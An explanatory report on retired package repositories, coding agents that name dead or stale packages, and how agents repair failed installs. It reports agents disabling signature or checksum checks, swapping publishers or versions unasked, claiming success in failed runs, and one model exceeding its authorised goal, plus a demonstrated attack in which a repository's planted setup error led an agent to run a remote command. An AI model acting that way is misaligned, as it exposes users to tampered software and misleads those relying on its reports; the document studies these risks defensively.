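CentOS, a free version of Red Hat's Linux distribution, retired version 7 in a way that made failure almost immediate. Its package manager, yum, fetched a list of nearby mirrors from `mirrorlist.centos.org` before contacting a repository. If that name stopped working, a standard installation could not find any mirrors.

On 18 March 2024, Arrotin (2024) announced in *CentOS 7/8s EOL* that when support ended on 30 June, the project would move the packages to an archive at `vault.centos.org`, leave only a short readme file on the main mirror and delete the domain-name records for the mirror list. Arrotin acknowledged that yum would then stop working for anyone who had not switched to the archive or an internal mirror, but saw an advantage in this because people would at least learn to expect no more updates.

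Arrotin had expected the records to disappear in the weeks after support ended, but they were gone within a day or so. *mirrorlist.centos.org no longer online* (Rosdi, 2024) reports that the name failed to resolve on 1 July during a build of Ollama, a program for running language models whose build process still used CentOS 7. TuxCare, which sells extended support for old Linux systems, records the resulting yum error as `Could not resolve host: mirrorlist.centos.org; Unknown error`. Vasquez (2024), in *How to get updates after CentOS 7 end of life*, quotes a second message, `Cannot find a valid baseurl`. Neither message shows that support has ended, so an agent could easily mistake the problem for a broken network connection. The project's ticket for the closure, arrfab's *Decommission legacy mirrorlist.centos.org infra*, confirms that the servers were deleted as well.

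A comment in CentOS's configuration file suggested switching to another line if the mirror list failed, but this advice was also out of date. The other line pointed to `mirror.centos.org`, where the CentOS 7 directory by then held only a readme calling it deprecated, according to *Empty CentOS 7 repository mirrors and how they break CI/CD pipelines*. Anyone who followed the comment because the mirror list's domain did not resolve would still find no packages.

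The most popular answer to Rosdi's question gave three commands that point yum at the archive. Users reported that the commands worked, but the archive no longer receives updates. Commenters warned that its software would become increasingly outdated, and Rosdi agreed that this was a temporary workaround and that the proper solution was a newer distribution. Because the commands remove the obvious error, nobody notices that the software is out of date. The archive can also be so slow that it seems to be offline. *CentOS 7 EOL* (2024) warned in advance that it was a single server with few mirrors and would probably respond very slowly.

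Many machines were affected. Red Hat (2024) cites network scans by the firm Lansweeper in which 26% of the scannable Linux machines ran CentOS 7. The scans covered Lansweeper's customers, so the share among all Linux machines may be quite different.

### Debian 10 and Debian 11

Debian also moves old releases to an archive, but in stages. Debian (2024) announced that security updates for Debian 10 ("buster") would end on 30 June 2024. The main mirrors kept most of the release's files for about another year. During that time, `apt-get update` and `apt-get install` worked normally on a Debian 10 machine, but the official repositories supplied no new security fixes.

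The files disappeared in July 2025. Dom (2025) ran `apt-get update` in a `debian:10` container. All three configured sources returned a 404, and apt showed an error that the repository `does not have a Release file`.

The image itself was still available to download, with the old addresses built in. Dom asked whether Debian would publish one last version that pointed to the archive. Until someone corrects the image, an agent that builds on it will run into the dead address on its first update, even if its own knowledge is current. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had the same problem on its own machines. Wikimedia's *Deal with archival of Buster on Debian mirrors* lists two tasks: to stop building containers on Debian 10, and to give the remaining machines a dummy package source, which would supply no fixes but would keep `apt-get update` from failing.

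A release can also disappear piece by piece. In March 2024, more than a year before the final removal, Debian planned to delete the Debian 10 files for processor types that its long-term support team did not cover. *Debian 10 "buster" moved to archive.debian.org*, a notice forwarded by Meeuwissen (2024), warned that the remaining `Release` files would then refer to files that no longer existed. Ansgar (2025) described a similar partial removal for Debian 11 ("bullseye") in *Debian 10/buster will be removed from archive*. The same configuration line could therefore work on one machine and fail on another with a different type of processor.

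Debian 11's collection of newer programs, `bullseye-backports`, also left the main mirrors in July 2025, although the release itself had security support for another year. When a user asked whether this was a mistake, Adam (2025) replied in *Bullseye-backport release in mirrors* that Debian supports backports for only one year after the next release comes out, and that the removal was arguably overdue. An agent that assumed `bullseye-backports` was still on the main mirrors because Debian 11 was still supported would have been wrong.

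Support for Debian 11 ended on 31 August 2026, as Linuxiac's *Debian 11 “Bullseye” Is Now Officially Unsupported* reported. If Debian follows its past pattern, the main mirrors will keep serving the release for some time without fixes. A machine that still relies on them could miss many fixes. According to Freexian (2026), a company that organises the long-term support work, the team fixed 231 known vulnerabilities in June 2026 alone, across the releases it then covered. Freexian still offers fixes for Debian 11 through a separate extended service, but a machine that uses only the standard addresses won't receive them.

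### How often models name dead addresses

The retirements show how addresses fail but not how often a model produces one. The broadest count comes from Li and Gao, who built a tool called SSCGuard to question models and check every outside component in their answers. They collected 104,782 coding questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and put each one in four ways: as written, with a request for example code, with a request for one package, and with a request for five packages. Another 20,010 questions asked for a configuration file for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and testing projects:

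104,782 × 4 + 20,010 = 439,138 prompts

The four models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8b and Llama-3.1-sonar, a version adapted by the search company Perplexity. SSCGuard extracted the packages, web addresses and build plugins from the answers and looked each one up. A *build plugin* is a ready-made step that a configuration file fetches from someone's GitHub repository, as in `actions/checkout@v4`.

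| Problem | How SSCGuard checked | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Web resource is absent | Requested the address and recorded a 404 | 13.3% to 23.3% |
| Nobody owns the domain | If the server was unreachable, asked the domain seller GoDaddy whether the name was available | 1.7% to 3.4% |
| GitHub account does not exist | Looked up the account after a repository returned a 404 | 5.8% to 18.0% |
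| Package does not exist | Asked the registry | 33.0% to 52.8% |
| Package is deprecated | Asked the registries for npm, PHP and Perl, which mark such packages | 2.6% to 4.7% |
| Build plugin does not exist | Asked GitHub | 70.3% to 96.0% |
| Build plugin has moved | Requested the old location and looked for a redirect | 0.4% to 0.6% |

Only the rows for deprecated packages and moved plugins clearly measure outdated knowledge. A 404 shows that a file is missing now, but the file may have been deleted or may never have existed. Similarly, an unowned domain may have expired or may never have been registered. Li and Gao classify absent web resources as outdated, which is reasonable for the scripts and stylesheets that made up most of them, but their check can't distinguish old addresses from invented ones.

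In one case, GPT-4o-mini referred to a real address it had learned, `camanjs.com`, which used to belong to the npm package `caman`. The package still had 433 downloads a week, but the domain had expired and was for sale.

None of the moved plugins could be taken over at the time of the test because their old account names were all still registered. Nonexistent plugins were a bigger problem because 15% to 35% of the accounts they named, depending on the model, were available to register. Li and Gao also found many npm packages that their owners had withdrawn and could republish with different code.

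The very high rates need careful interpretation. PHP packages have two-part names, and the models often gave only one part, which raised the figure for nonexistent packages. When asked for a single PHP package, GPT-4o-mini gave only one part of the name 61% of the time. The wording of the questions may also have raised the plugin rate. The researchers took questions about other build services, such as Jenkins, and replaced the service's name with GitHub Actions, so some questions may ask for a plugin that nobody has written.

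Asking directly for a component led models to name more unregistered domains and nonexistent packages. Of the domains Llama-3.1-8b named, 0.3% were unregistered when the prompt was a plain question and 4.6% when it asked for a package. With the same change in prompt, GPT-4o-mini's rate of nonexistent Python packages rose from 8.4% to 37.1%.

### Asking the model to check itself

Li and Gao also tested a remedy they call *Chain-of-Confirmation*. The model first lists the packages in the code it has written, then answers yes or no to whether each package exists in its registry, and finally rewrites the code using only the packages it has confirmed. The researchers tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 20,721 questions and compared it with two single instructions.

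| Method | Packages named | Nonexistent packages | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,925 | 146 | 7.48% |
| Told not to recommend packages or addresses that can't be reached | 1,398 | 90 | 6.43% |
| Told to avoid packages and addresses | 809 | 46 | 5.68% |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 3.63% |

(The first rate should be 7.58%, since 146 ÷ 1,925 = 0.0758.)

Chain-of-Confirmation halved the error rate, and the model still named more than four-fifths as many packages as in its original answers. The instruction to avoid packages worked mostly by making the model name fewer of them. In Chain-of-Confirmation, the model confirms each name from memory, without contacting the registry. This can catch a name the model just made up, but is unlikely to catch an address that was real when the training data was collected, because the model would remember it as valid. The researchers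 tested the method only on package names, not on domains or repositories. They also suggest placing SSCGuard between the model and the developer. Its live requests would detect a dead address but not a frozen repository that still responds.

### What current agents do

The SSCGuard models have long been superseded and answered without tools, so their rates don't reliably indicate how current agents perform. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, report the closest recent measurement. They study outdated versions instead of dead addresses, but they test how much current agents still rely on memory.

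Sharma and colleagues gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three times each. The tasks covered six package systems and never mentioned a package, so the agent had to choose one. The researchers counted the agent's version choice as stale if it ruled out the latest release. Opus made a stale choice in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

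Nearly all the difference between package systems came from whether the agent looked up the version. For npm and PyPI, neither agent chose an outdated version, mainly because they used install commands that fetch the latest one. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents chose outdated versions there in all 30 runs. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus (12 of 116) and 22% for DeepSeek (24 of 109). A few of these choices were deliberate and sensible, such as an older release that worked with the software already on the machine.

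The results for Maven, a package system for Java, show the same pattern. Opus consulted the main registry in 24 of 30 runs and was out of date in 6. DeepSeek consulted it in only 14 and was out of date in 19. Looking things up didn't always help, because the source could also be out of date. DeepSeek twice used a Maven search service whose outdated index listed old versions of two packages as the newest. The service responded normally, so the agent had no reason to doubt it.

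The plugins in these runs were real, unlike most of those in the SSCGuard study. This may be because the models were better, but the researchers built their tasks around the ten most-downloaded packages in each system, which models are most likely to get right. How often current agents try a dead repository address is still unknown.

An agent can also reject correct information because the information is newer than its training data. Sharma and colleagues ran the tasks again with a checker that blocked stale versions and gave the agent the current one. DeepSeek flagged the checker's messages as a possible prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in 2 Maven runs. It sometimes accepted the correction after checking the official source, but in one run it rejected it, stating that version 7 of a plugin did not exist. Opus accepted the same corrections without flagging them. The researchers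 attribute the difference to how the two programs delivered the message. Claude Code labels it as feedback from a check the user has installed, while OpenCode passed it on as an error without identifying its author.

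## What agents do when a source fails

When a package source fails, the agent can report the problem and stop, but it will usually look for a *fallback*, a substitute for the intended source or version, so it can finish its task. The fallback it chooses determines who supplies the software, and the user may see only that the install eventually worked.

### The repair loop

An agent handles a failed install by trial and error. It reads the command's output and exit code (a number that is zero if the command succeeded), guesses the cause, changes something and runs the command again. It stops when the command succeeds, the project's tests pass, it gives up, or it reaches a limit on time or steps.

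Suppose the vendor of `exampledb`, the database from the earlier example, has moved its repository and replaced its signing key. The agent gets a 404, finds the new address on the vendor's website, edits apt's source line and tries again. Apt doesn't have the new key, so it rejects the repository. The agent can download the key from the vendor, or it can add the option `trusted=yes` to the source line, which makes apt accept the repository without a valid signature. Either change makes the next `apt-get update` succeed. An agent that only checks whether the update succeeds has no reason to prefer downloading the key, and adding the option is quicker.

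A failed install can also create package conflicts that a simple undo doesn't remove, which *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats as one of the main difficulties of automated setup. The paper's agent saves a snapshot of the container before it tries a stored fix, and it can return to any earlier snapshot if the fix doesn't work. An agent without snapshots has to track and reverse each change itself. If it misses one, an extra index or proxy setting from an abandoned attempt stays in the configuration, and later installs use it.

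Sometimes an agent tries one fix after another and never recovers. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, describes one such run from SetupBench, a set of 93 tasks in which an agent starts with a bare Linux system and must set up software. The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to set up Prometheus, a monitoring program written in Go. It switched among installing Go, building the program, downloading dependencies, changing proxy and checksum settings, adding time limits and clearing locks from the package cache. Many attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download. Of the commands that installed or configured something, 41.9% failed. Only 18.8% of the agent's attempts to recover from an error worked, and it scored zero on the task.

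The Prometheus run went much worse than average. Across all the SetupBench tasks, the same agent solved 59.1%, 9.0% of such commands failed, and 85.5% of recoveries succeeded. In the Prometheus run, the agent responded to a download problem by changing the settings for both where Go gets its code and how Go checks it. It is unclear from the account of the run whether the agent ever turned off the checksum check.

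The recovery rates call for some caution. The same DeepSeek model judged whether each recovery had worked, and an attempt counted as successful if it resolved the error or clearly moved the task past it. Turning off a check that blocks a download would therefore count as a successful recovery.

### The usual changes, from safest to riskiest

Agents choose from a fairly small set of repairs. The table puts them in rough order of risk.

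| Change | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same command | The source, the version and every check | Time |
| Correct the address | The publisher, and the signature check if the agent also gets the right key | Certainty about who runs the new address, until the agent confirms it |
| Switch to another mirror | The package name and usually the version | Recent updates, if the mirror is behind, and some protection if the package manager has no signed list |
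| Use the distribution's own package | The distribution's signature and maintenance | The version the user wanted, often in favour of an older one |
| Loosen a pin | The source and its checks | The exact version that the project's developers tested |
| Switch package manager | The general aim of the install | The lockfile, and possibly the publisher, since another registry may give the same name to someone else |
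| Build from source | The publisher, if the agent finds the right code repository | The archive's signed hashes and its automatic updates |
| Run a script from a web page | An encrypted connection to the server | A fixed version, and control over what else the script changes |
| Turn off a check | A command that finishes | The ability to notice an altered or substituted file |

The order depends on the package manager. Switching mirrors is fairly safe with apt, which checks the archive's signature, but pip accepts whatever the new mirror supplies unless the project's own files contain hashes. Turning off a check comes last because a wrong address or a tampered mirror may then no longer produce an error, which makes the other changes riskier too.

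The safer way to install missing software can supply a version too old for the project. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two attempts to set up Nuxt, a framework for building websites. One agent found that Node.js was missing and installed the distribution's package with apt. The package was version 12.22.9, but Nuxt needed version 20. The agent then tried forced reinstalls and reset the project's files, but never got the tests to run. The other agent had notes from earlier setup tasks. It used nvm, a version manager for Node.js, to get version 20, and its tests ran. People usually install nvm by running a script from its GitHub repository, so this agent probably gave up apt's signature check to get the version it needed.

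Switching package managers after a failed install can cause further errors. Zhou and colleagues give the example of FHEMPY, a Python extension for smart-home software. The project uses Poetry, a Python package manager with its own lockfile. When `poetry install` failed because of a conflict between locked packages, an agent called Repo2Run repeated similar commands and then fell back on `pip install`. Pip ignores Poetry's lockfile, so the versions drifted and more dependency errors followed. SetupX stores lessons from such failures for later tasks, and one of them is to resolve the conflict inside Poetry instead of bypassing it. That lesson has a record of 37 successes and 15 failures.

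SetupX's own agent used a similar workaround for ERPNext, a business program built on a framework called Frappe. The latest source needed Python 3.14, and the container had 3.11. The agent installed Python 3.13, which was still too old. To get past the requirement, it then changed the user's version of Frappe, fetching an older release from GitHub that accepted Python 3.13. Both programs could then be imported, but the database never started.

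### How often repairs work

Research on environment setup gives some idea of how well agents handle these failures. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in installation instructions to find the step at which agents go wrong. They took working README files from 323 projects and used language models to add realistic errors, such as a missing package, a wrong file path or an unsupported Python version. After checking that the errors broke the setup, they had 4,201 faulty READMEs, most with one or two errors. Each agent had to identify the errors, propose fixes and write a script to set up the project.

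The best combination, Repo2Run with Claude 4 Sonnet, described 52.2% of the errors correctly and proposed a correct fix for 47.3%, but only 22.9% of its scripts produced a working environment. Part of the drop comes from READMEs with several errors, where missing one is enough to fail. Agents also sometimes proposed the right fix but left it out of the script. All the models are from 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the gap between diagnosing and fixing errors is worth testing again on newer models.

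*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harder tasks. For each task, an agent received a research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and had to get the code running. A hidden test then ran a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments. The 51 tasks came from work published between 2008 and 2025, so some depended on software that had since changed a great deal. Success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

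The four main studies define success differently:

| Study | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result | Failures involving dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 4,201 faulty READMEs | The environment builds and the tests run | 22.9% | The researchers chose the mix of errors |
| Wang and colleagues | 51 research projects | The chosen experiment gives the expected output | 51.0% | 17.7% of 181 failed runs |
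| Zhou and colleagues | 100 Python projects | Two auditing agents find no fault in the setup | 92% | 38% had version conflicts and 63% had faulty installs, of 8 failures |
| Chen and colleagues | 112 projects in nine languages | The tests run to the end, even if some fail | 75.0% | 60% had problems with compiler or runtime versions or with activating tools, of 25 failures |

The dependency figures are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues' 17.7% counts only runs in which an automatic log check detected a dependency error. When a separate agent diagnosed the failed runs in more detail, it found dependency problems in 41 of the 50 tasks that at least one model had failed. That 82% probably overstates how often dependencies cause failures, because a task counts if any of its failed runs had a dependency problem, even alongside other problems. The SetupX percentages are based on groups of three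 and five projects, and a project can appear in both.

Zhou and colleagues ran every system on the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so Anthropic's agent program, Claude Code, scored 73% in their test without Anthropic's models. SetupX scored 82% without its store of past lessons and 92% with it. EnvPilot's memory raised its success rate by a similar amount, from 62.5% to 75.0%.

Wang and colleagues also examined what agents did immediately after a command failed. In successful runs, agents read the logs or changed the command 52.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% in failed runs. In failed runs, they more often waited or repeated themselves (56.9% against 41.0%), and further retries don't help when a repository is dead. Some of the difference may reflect harder tasks, and the figures for waiting or repeating include slow commands that the agent's tools had stopped waiting for.

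### Repairs that go right

Many dead addresses have a correct fix, and the publisher often documents it, as the Kubernetes project did for its old repository. Spira and colleagues tested agents on a similar problem, and those that searched first nearly always found the right repository address.

Reading the project's own files can help as well. One SetupX task involved a client for the TerminusDB database, and the client's main tests need a running server. The agent worked this out from the configuration and test files, started the server, confirmed that it responded and ran the tests. 122 tests passed and 5 were skipped. An agent based on Qwen Code also started the server, but the agent stopped after confirming that the tests could be listed.

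None of the setup studies counts dead package sources separately, so they don't show how often agents repair one correctly. The gains from stored lessons suggest that good information helps a lot, but lessons can become outdated. For example, the note that Nuxt needs Node.js 20 will be wrong if Nuxt changes its requirement. SetupX lowers the rank of advice that stops working, so it should demote advice that points to a dead address. It is less likely to demote advice that points to a frozen repository, because installs from it still succeed.

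### What a passing test rewards

Setup benchmarks mostly measure whether the software runs. Kuang and colleagues list four earlier ones, which score successful builds, passing tests or missing imports. Chen and colleagues count a setup as successful if the project's tests run to the end. These are sensible ways to test whether an agent can prepare a working environment, but they give no credit for getting the software from the right publisher. The reviewers who rated the ERPNext setup checked whether the project's files were complete, its packages could be imported and their versions were compatible, but their criteria did not include where Frappe came from.

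Suppose three agents get the signature error in the `exampledb` example. One finds the vendor's new key, another turns off the check, and the third reports that it can't verify the repository and stops. If the test is whether the database runs, the first two get full marks and the third gets none. The agent that turned off the check may even score best, because searching for the key takes time and steps. Developers also train agents on tasks with tests like this, which could teach them to turn off checks, though these studies don't show that it has.

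Stored experience can have the same bias. SetupX credits a piece of advice if the agent followed it and the problem was solved or clearly improved. EnvPilot keeps fixes that worked in earlier runs. Neither rule would exclude a fix that worked by skipping verification, and agents working on other projects would then receive it as proven advice.

Stricter tests help, but only with the problems they are designed to detect. Zhou and colleagues compared three setup tools' success signals, such as an install command exiting without an error, with the findings of their auditing agents. The signals overstated success by 23 to 52 percentage points. The largest gap was for an automatic check for missing imports, which 90% of projects passed, while only 38% passed the audit. The auditing agents tried the documented commands and ran the tests, which is a much better check of whether the software works.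 However, a package from the wrong publisher could also pass this audit if it worked as expected.

Bin and colleagues found the same separation across benchmarks for command-line agents. Of the benchmarks they classified, only BashArena and ClawSafety explicitly score whether the agent respects permissions and safety limits. Bin and colleagues recommend measuring this together with task success. For package sources, a benchmark could compare the agent's final source settings and package hashes with those of a correct installation.

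### Errors that an attacker can plant

Attackers can also use the repair loop to influence the agent. Error messages often come from the project's own scripts, so whoever wrote the project can choose their text. An agent that treats every error as a neutral description of the problem may follow a suggestion planted by an attacker.

Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code in June 2026, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported. They prepared a GitHub repository that looked normal and contained no malicious code. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, the agent responded to a routine setup error by running a script from the project. The script fetched a command from outside the repository and executed it, giving the researchers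 control of the machine. Scanning the repository beforehand would not have revealed the command.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work. A person could fall for it too, since running a project's setup script after an error is normal. The agent is more exposed because it may go from the error to the script without anyone looking at either. Better debugging skills don't solve this, because the agent fixed the error by following the project's instructions.

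### Telling the user about a substitution

If a user asks for the vendor's current `exampledb` and the agent installs Debian's older version instead, the user needs to know. A useful report would include the source that failed, the source that replaced it, the version installed, any check the agent skipped and any setting it left behind. If the agent reports only that the database is installed and running, its statement is true but omits these details.

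DeployBench provides indirect evidence about how agents report their work. Wang and colleagues told each agent to finish with a written record of the outcome as success, partial or failed. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent chose to stop before running out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these and partial success in 32. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to stop in a combined 32 failed runs and reported success in all of them.

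Most of these reports look like mistakes rather than concealment. Those three models always ran a meaningful check before finishing, but the check was easier than the hidden test or tested something else. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex tried a new training method on a toy model and reported success, although the environment lacked a package that the paper's experiment needed. Only one of the 33 runs that ended with a report of partial success passed the hidden test, so such reports were a good warning.

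The reporting instructions called for exact package versions and code revisions where possible, but they called for the source of only one item, the system image of a virtual machine. An agent could therefore have followed every reporting instruction and kept an accurate record without mentioning that it had switched to another package index.

Agents sometimes admit that they are stuck. When GPT-5.4-Mini could not adapt SILT, a storage system from 2011, to the current version of a library SILT depends on, it reported partial success instead of claiming that the setup worked. A substitution may be easier to leave out of a report because it gives the agent a working result to show.

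Whether the agent should ask first depends on how much the substitution changes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps itself and waiting for the user on consequential decisions. Correcting an address from the vendor's own page is arguably routine, while changing the publisher or turning off a signature check is not. The agent has to make that distinction itself, often from only an error message. Newer models seem better at respecting limits when a task is hard or impossible. In an OpenAI test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But a user who only asks for a working database may not have set any limit on where it comes from. For the riskier substitutions, a note in the final report comes too late, because the new package may already have run its install script with administrator rights.

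## How a changed source changes the installed version

The installed version can change without the agent choosing a different one. When a package source appears, disappears or moves up the list, the resolver has a different set of versions to pick from, so the same command may install something else. If a source fails, one package manager may stop with an error, while another may install an old release or a stranger's package.

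### How resolvers choose among sources

Pip pools all its sources. According to pip's manual, it checks every configured location, gives none of them priority and takes the latest version that meets the requirements. If V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ are the sets of versions that *n* sources offer, pip installs

max { v ∈ V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ : v meets the requirements }

By default, pip ignores pre-releases and keeps an installed version that already meets the requirements. When it installs a package fresh, it chooses the highest eligible version across its sources, so adding a source can raise the version but not lower it, and losing a source can lower it but not raise it, though conflicts between dependencies can complicate this. If two sources offer the same version, pip accepts either, because it is designed on the assumption that different files have different version numbers. An honest mirror meets that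 assumption, but an attacker can give a different file an existing version number.

Apt looks at priority before it looks at version numbers. It gives each version *v* a priority P(v) and picks the version with the largest pair

(P(v), v), for v ∈ V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ

where a higher priority always beats a higher version number. According to Ubuntu's *apt_preferences*, a version from an ordinary repository has priority 500 and the version already on the machine has priority 100. A vendor's repository gets the same 500 as Ubuntu's own, so until someone sets priorities by hand, apt takes the highest version number, much as pip does. A negative priority rules a version out. Apt also refuses to replace an installed version with an older one unless the older one has a priority above 1000. The manual's example uses 1001 to take the Perl language from version 5.36 back to 5.32.

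uv, a newer package manager for Python, goes through its indexes in order instead. Astral's *Package indexes*, the manual page from the company that makes uv, explains that it stops at the first index that has the package and ignores newer versions on later ones. PyPI comes last unless the user changes this. Python's *PEP 766*, a proposal for Python's packaging tools, calls uv's rule *index priority* and pip's rule *version priority*. uv also has a setting that imitates pip, named `unsafe-best-match`.

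Conda has three settings for choosing between channels. Under the default, *flexible* channel priority, it prefers any version from a higher channel to any version from a lower one, but can use a lower channel to satisfy a dependency. Under *strict* priority, it ignores a lower channel's copy of any package that a higher channel also has, even if that makes the installation impossible. If the user disables channel priority, conda prefers the highest version and uses channel order only to break ties. Because `conda config --add channels` puts the new channel at the top of the list, an agent that adds a channel for one missing package may replace newer packages with older ones the next time it builds an environment. An earlier edition of conda's manual said that users could safely add channels at the bottom of the list. The current edition no longer says this and advises against mixing channels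 in one environment.

Go tries the addresses in `GOPROXY` from left to right, and the punctuation between them determines which errors make it try the next one. With a comma, Go continues only if the server returns a 404 or 410, which mean that the code isn't there. With a vertical bar, it continues after any error, including a timeout. The default setting has a comma between Google's mirror and `direct`, so an outage at the mirror stops the download. Go uses `direct` mainly for private repositories. *Life of a Go module* explains that the mirror can't access them.

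When the Go developers discussed the vertical bar, one argument for it was that reliability mattered more than security at this point because `go.sum` already provides security. This is reasonable for a project with a complete `go.sum` file. Such a project also lists its required versions, so falling through to another address changes the server but not the version. But the result of a request for the latest version depends on which server responds.

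Suppose source A is listed first in the settings and has version 1.4.0 of a package, while source B is listed second and has 1.9.0. The user asks for the package without giving a version, on a machine that doesn't have it installed.

| Package manager | Installed version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| pip | 1.9.0 | It takes the highest version from either source |
| apt | 1.9.0 | Both sources have priority 500, so the version number decides |
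| uv | 1.4.0 | It stops at A |
| conda, flexible or strict | 1.4.0 | A is the higher channel, though flexible priority allows 1.9.0 if a dependency needs it |
| conda, priority disabled | 1.9.0 | The version number decides |
| Go, asked for the latest version | 1.4.0 | A answers, so Go doesn't ask B |

If A stays online but drops the package, the installed version in every row changes to 1.9.0. Giving A priority protects the user only while A has the package. B's package with the same name may be an unrelated project.

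### Node.js 22 on Ubuntu 24.04

Suppose a user asks an agent to install version 22 of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, on a new Ubuntu 24.04 machine. Ubuntu's own package is version 18.19.1. A company called NodeSource publishes newer ones, so the agent adds NodeSource's repository and runs

`apt-get update && apt-get install -y nodejs`

The `&&` tells the shell to run the second command only if the first one succeeds. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that NodeSource's package list contains only version 22.11.0. If apt can reach the repository, it compares

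(500, 18.19.1) and (500, 22.11.0)

and installs 22.11.0, because the priorities are equal and 22 is higher than 18.

Now suppose the repository's host name doesn't resolve, perhaps because the agent works in a sandbox whose name server only answers for approved hosts. `apt-get update` downloads Ubuntu's lists, fails to get NodeSource's, prints a warning and exits with code 0, so the shell goes on to the second command. The only version apt now knows about is

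(500, 18.19.1)

so it installs that one, also with exit code 0. The file has a valid signature and a matching hash, and it comes from Ubuntu. No step has failed as far as the exit codes show, but the user has a release four major versions older than the one requested. The Node.js project itself stopped fixing version 18 in April 2025.

If the agent has installed Ubuntu's Node.js package instead of NodeSource's, the first `npm` command fails because only NodeSource's package includes npm. The agent may then run `apt-get install npm`, which moves the installation further from what was requested. This adds Ubuntu's npm 9.2.0, which runs dependencies' install scripts without asking. The agent can't upgrade to npm 12 to fix this because Ubuntu's Node.js is too old, and even npm 11 needed Node.js 20.17 or later. If the project declares that it needs Node.js 22, npm by default only prints another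 warning.

A machine that has used the repository before still has NodeSource's old package list, so apt selects 22.11.0, tries to download it from the unreachable server and stops with an error. But deleting the old lists is a common remedy for apt problems, and Dockerfiles often do it to save space. The machine then behaves like a new one. If Node.js 22 is already installed, apt keeps it because it doesn't downgrade by default, but Node.js gets no more updates. One unreachable source can therefore leave some of a company's machines on an ageing version 22 and put version 18 on every new one.

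### Which apt errors stop the update

An unresolvable name stopped yum in the CentOS 7 case, but apt is more lenient. Apt's code for handling failed downloads, in Debian's *acquire-worker.cc*, treats some failures as temporary, including timeouts, refused connections, unresolvable names and servers that report too many requests. Apt retries these after increasing delays. If they still fail, the code in Debian's *update.cc* issues a warning, whereas other failures produce an error. The exit codes differ, but the message, which begins `Some index files failed to download`, is the same in both cases except for the `W:` or `E:` before it.

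| Problem | Result of `apt-get update` | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| The host name doesn't resolve | Warning | 0 |
| The server refuses the connection or doesn't answer | Warning | 0 |
| The server reports too many requests | Warning | 0 |
| The server has no `Release` file (404) | Error | 100 |
| A package list doesn't match its hash | Error | 100 |
| The machine has no route to the server | Error in a 2020 test | 100 |

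User reports mostly agree with the code. In Debian's *Bug#812365* (2025), someone set up a mirror that never responded, and apt 2.6.1 ended the update with warnings. In Launchpad's *What counts as transient errors in apt-get update?*, a hash mismatch on Ubuntu 18.04 returned exit code 100. The last row comes from Debian's *Bug#953726* (2020), which reported that the exit code was inconsistent. With the network switched off, apt 2.0 stopped if its proxy had a numerical address, but only warned if the proxy had a name it couldn't look up. When it stopped, it also reported that the repository `does not have a Release file`, although it had never reached the repository.

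This ordering is awkward for anyone worried about dead addresses, because a vendor that closes a repository but keeps its server running causes an error, while a vendor whose whole domain has vanished causes only a warning. Debian's *Bug#1017899* (2022) objected to how apt handles missing domains. The reporter wanted Debian's cloud images to try a vendor's mirror first and fall back to Debian's own, but apt retried a nonexistent domain several times before moving on. An apt developer replied that the behaviour was probably right, because some public Wi-Fi networks return false answers about domain names until the user logs in. On a laptop, that is a good reason to try again later, but a missing domain on a build server or in an agent's container is more likely to be a mistake or a closed service, and nobody will be there to try again.

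A script or an agent can make apt treat temporary failures as errors by using the option `--error-on=any`. Apt 2.1.16 added this option and closed Debian's *Bug#594813* (2021). In the Node.js example, `apt-get update --error-on=any` would exit with an error, so the `&&` would keep the second command from running. The option is off by default, so older scripts and most tutorials don't use it.

An unreachable source can also block updates from the sources that still work. *apt-get update stalls infinitely if DNS resolution fails* (Hahn, 2026) describes an Ubuntu 24.04 machine with some package sources inside a company network. When the connection to that network dropped, apt sometimes logged the failed DNS lookup as temporary and then waited indefinitely. The machine received no security updates from any source until Hahn stopped the process. Hahn could not reproduce the fault by hand, so it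 probably depends on another condition.

### How an exact version turns the change into an error

The install step accepted version 18 because the agent had asked for `nodejs` without a version. With an exact pin, the command is

`apt-get install -y nodejs=22.11.0-1nodesource1`

The pin `nodejs=22.11.0-1nodesource1` specifies the full version string, including NodeSource's own suffix. If NodeSource's list is missing, no available version matches, and apt stops with a version-not-found error. The agent now knows that something is wrong with the source. It may still loosen the pin, which is a common repair, but that choice will appear in its command history.

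Pinning an exact release keeps out later security fixes. Apt accepts a pattern such as `nodejs=22.*`, which allows any release in the 22 series but still fails if only version 18 is available. For most users, this pattern fits the request better than an exact release.

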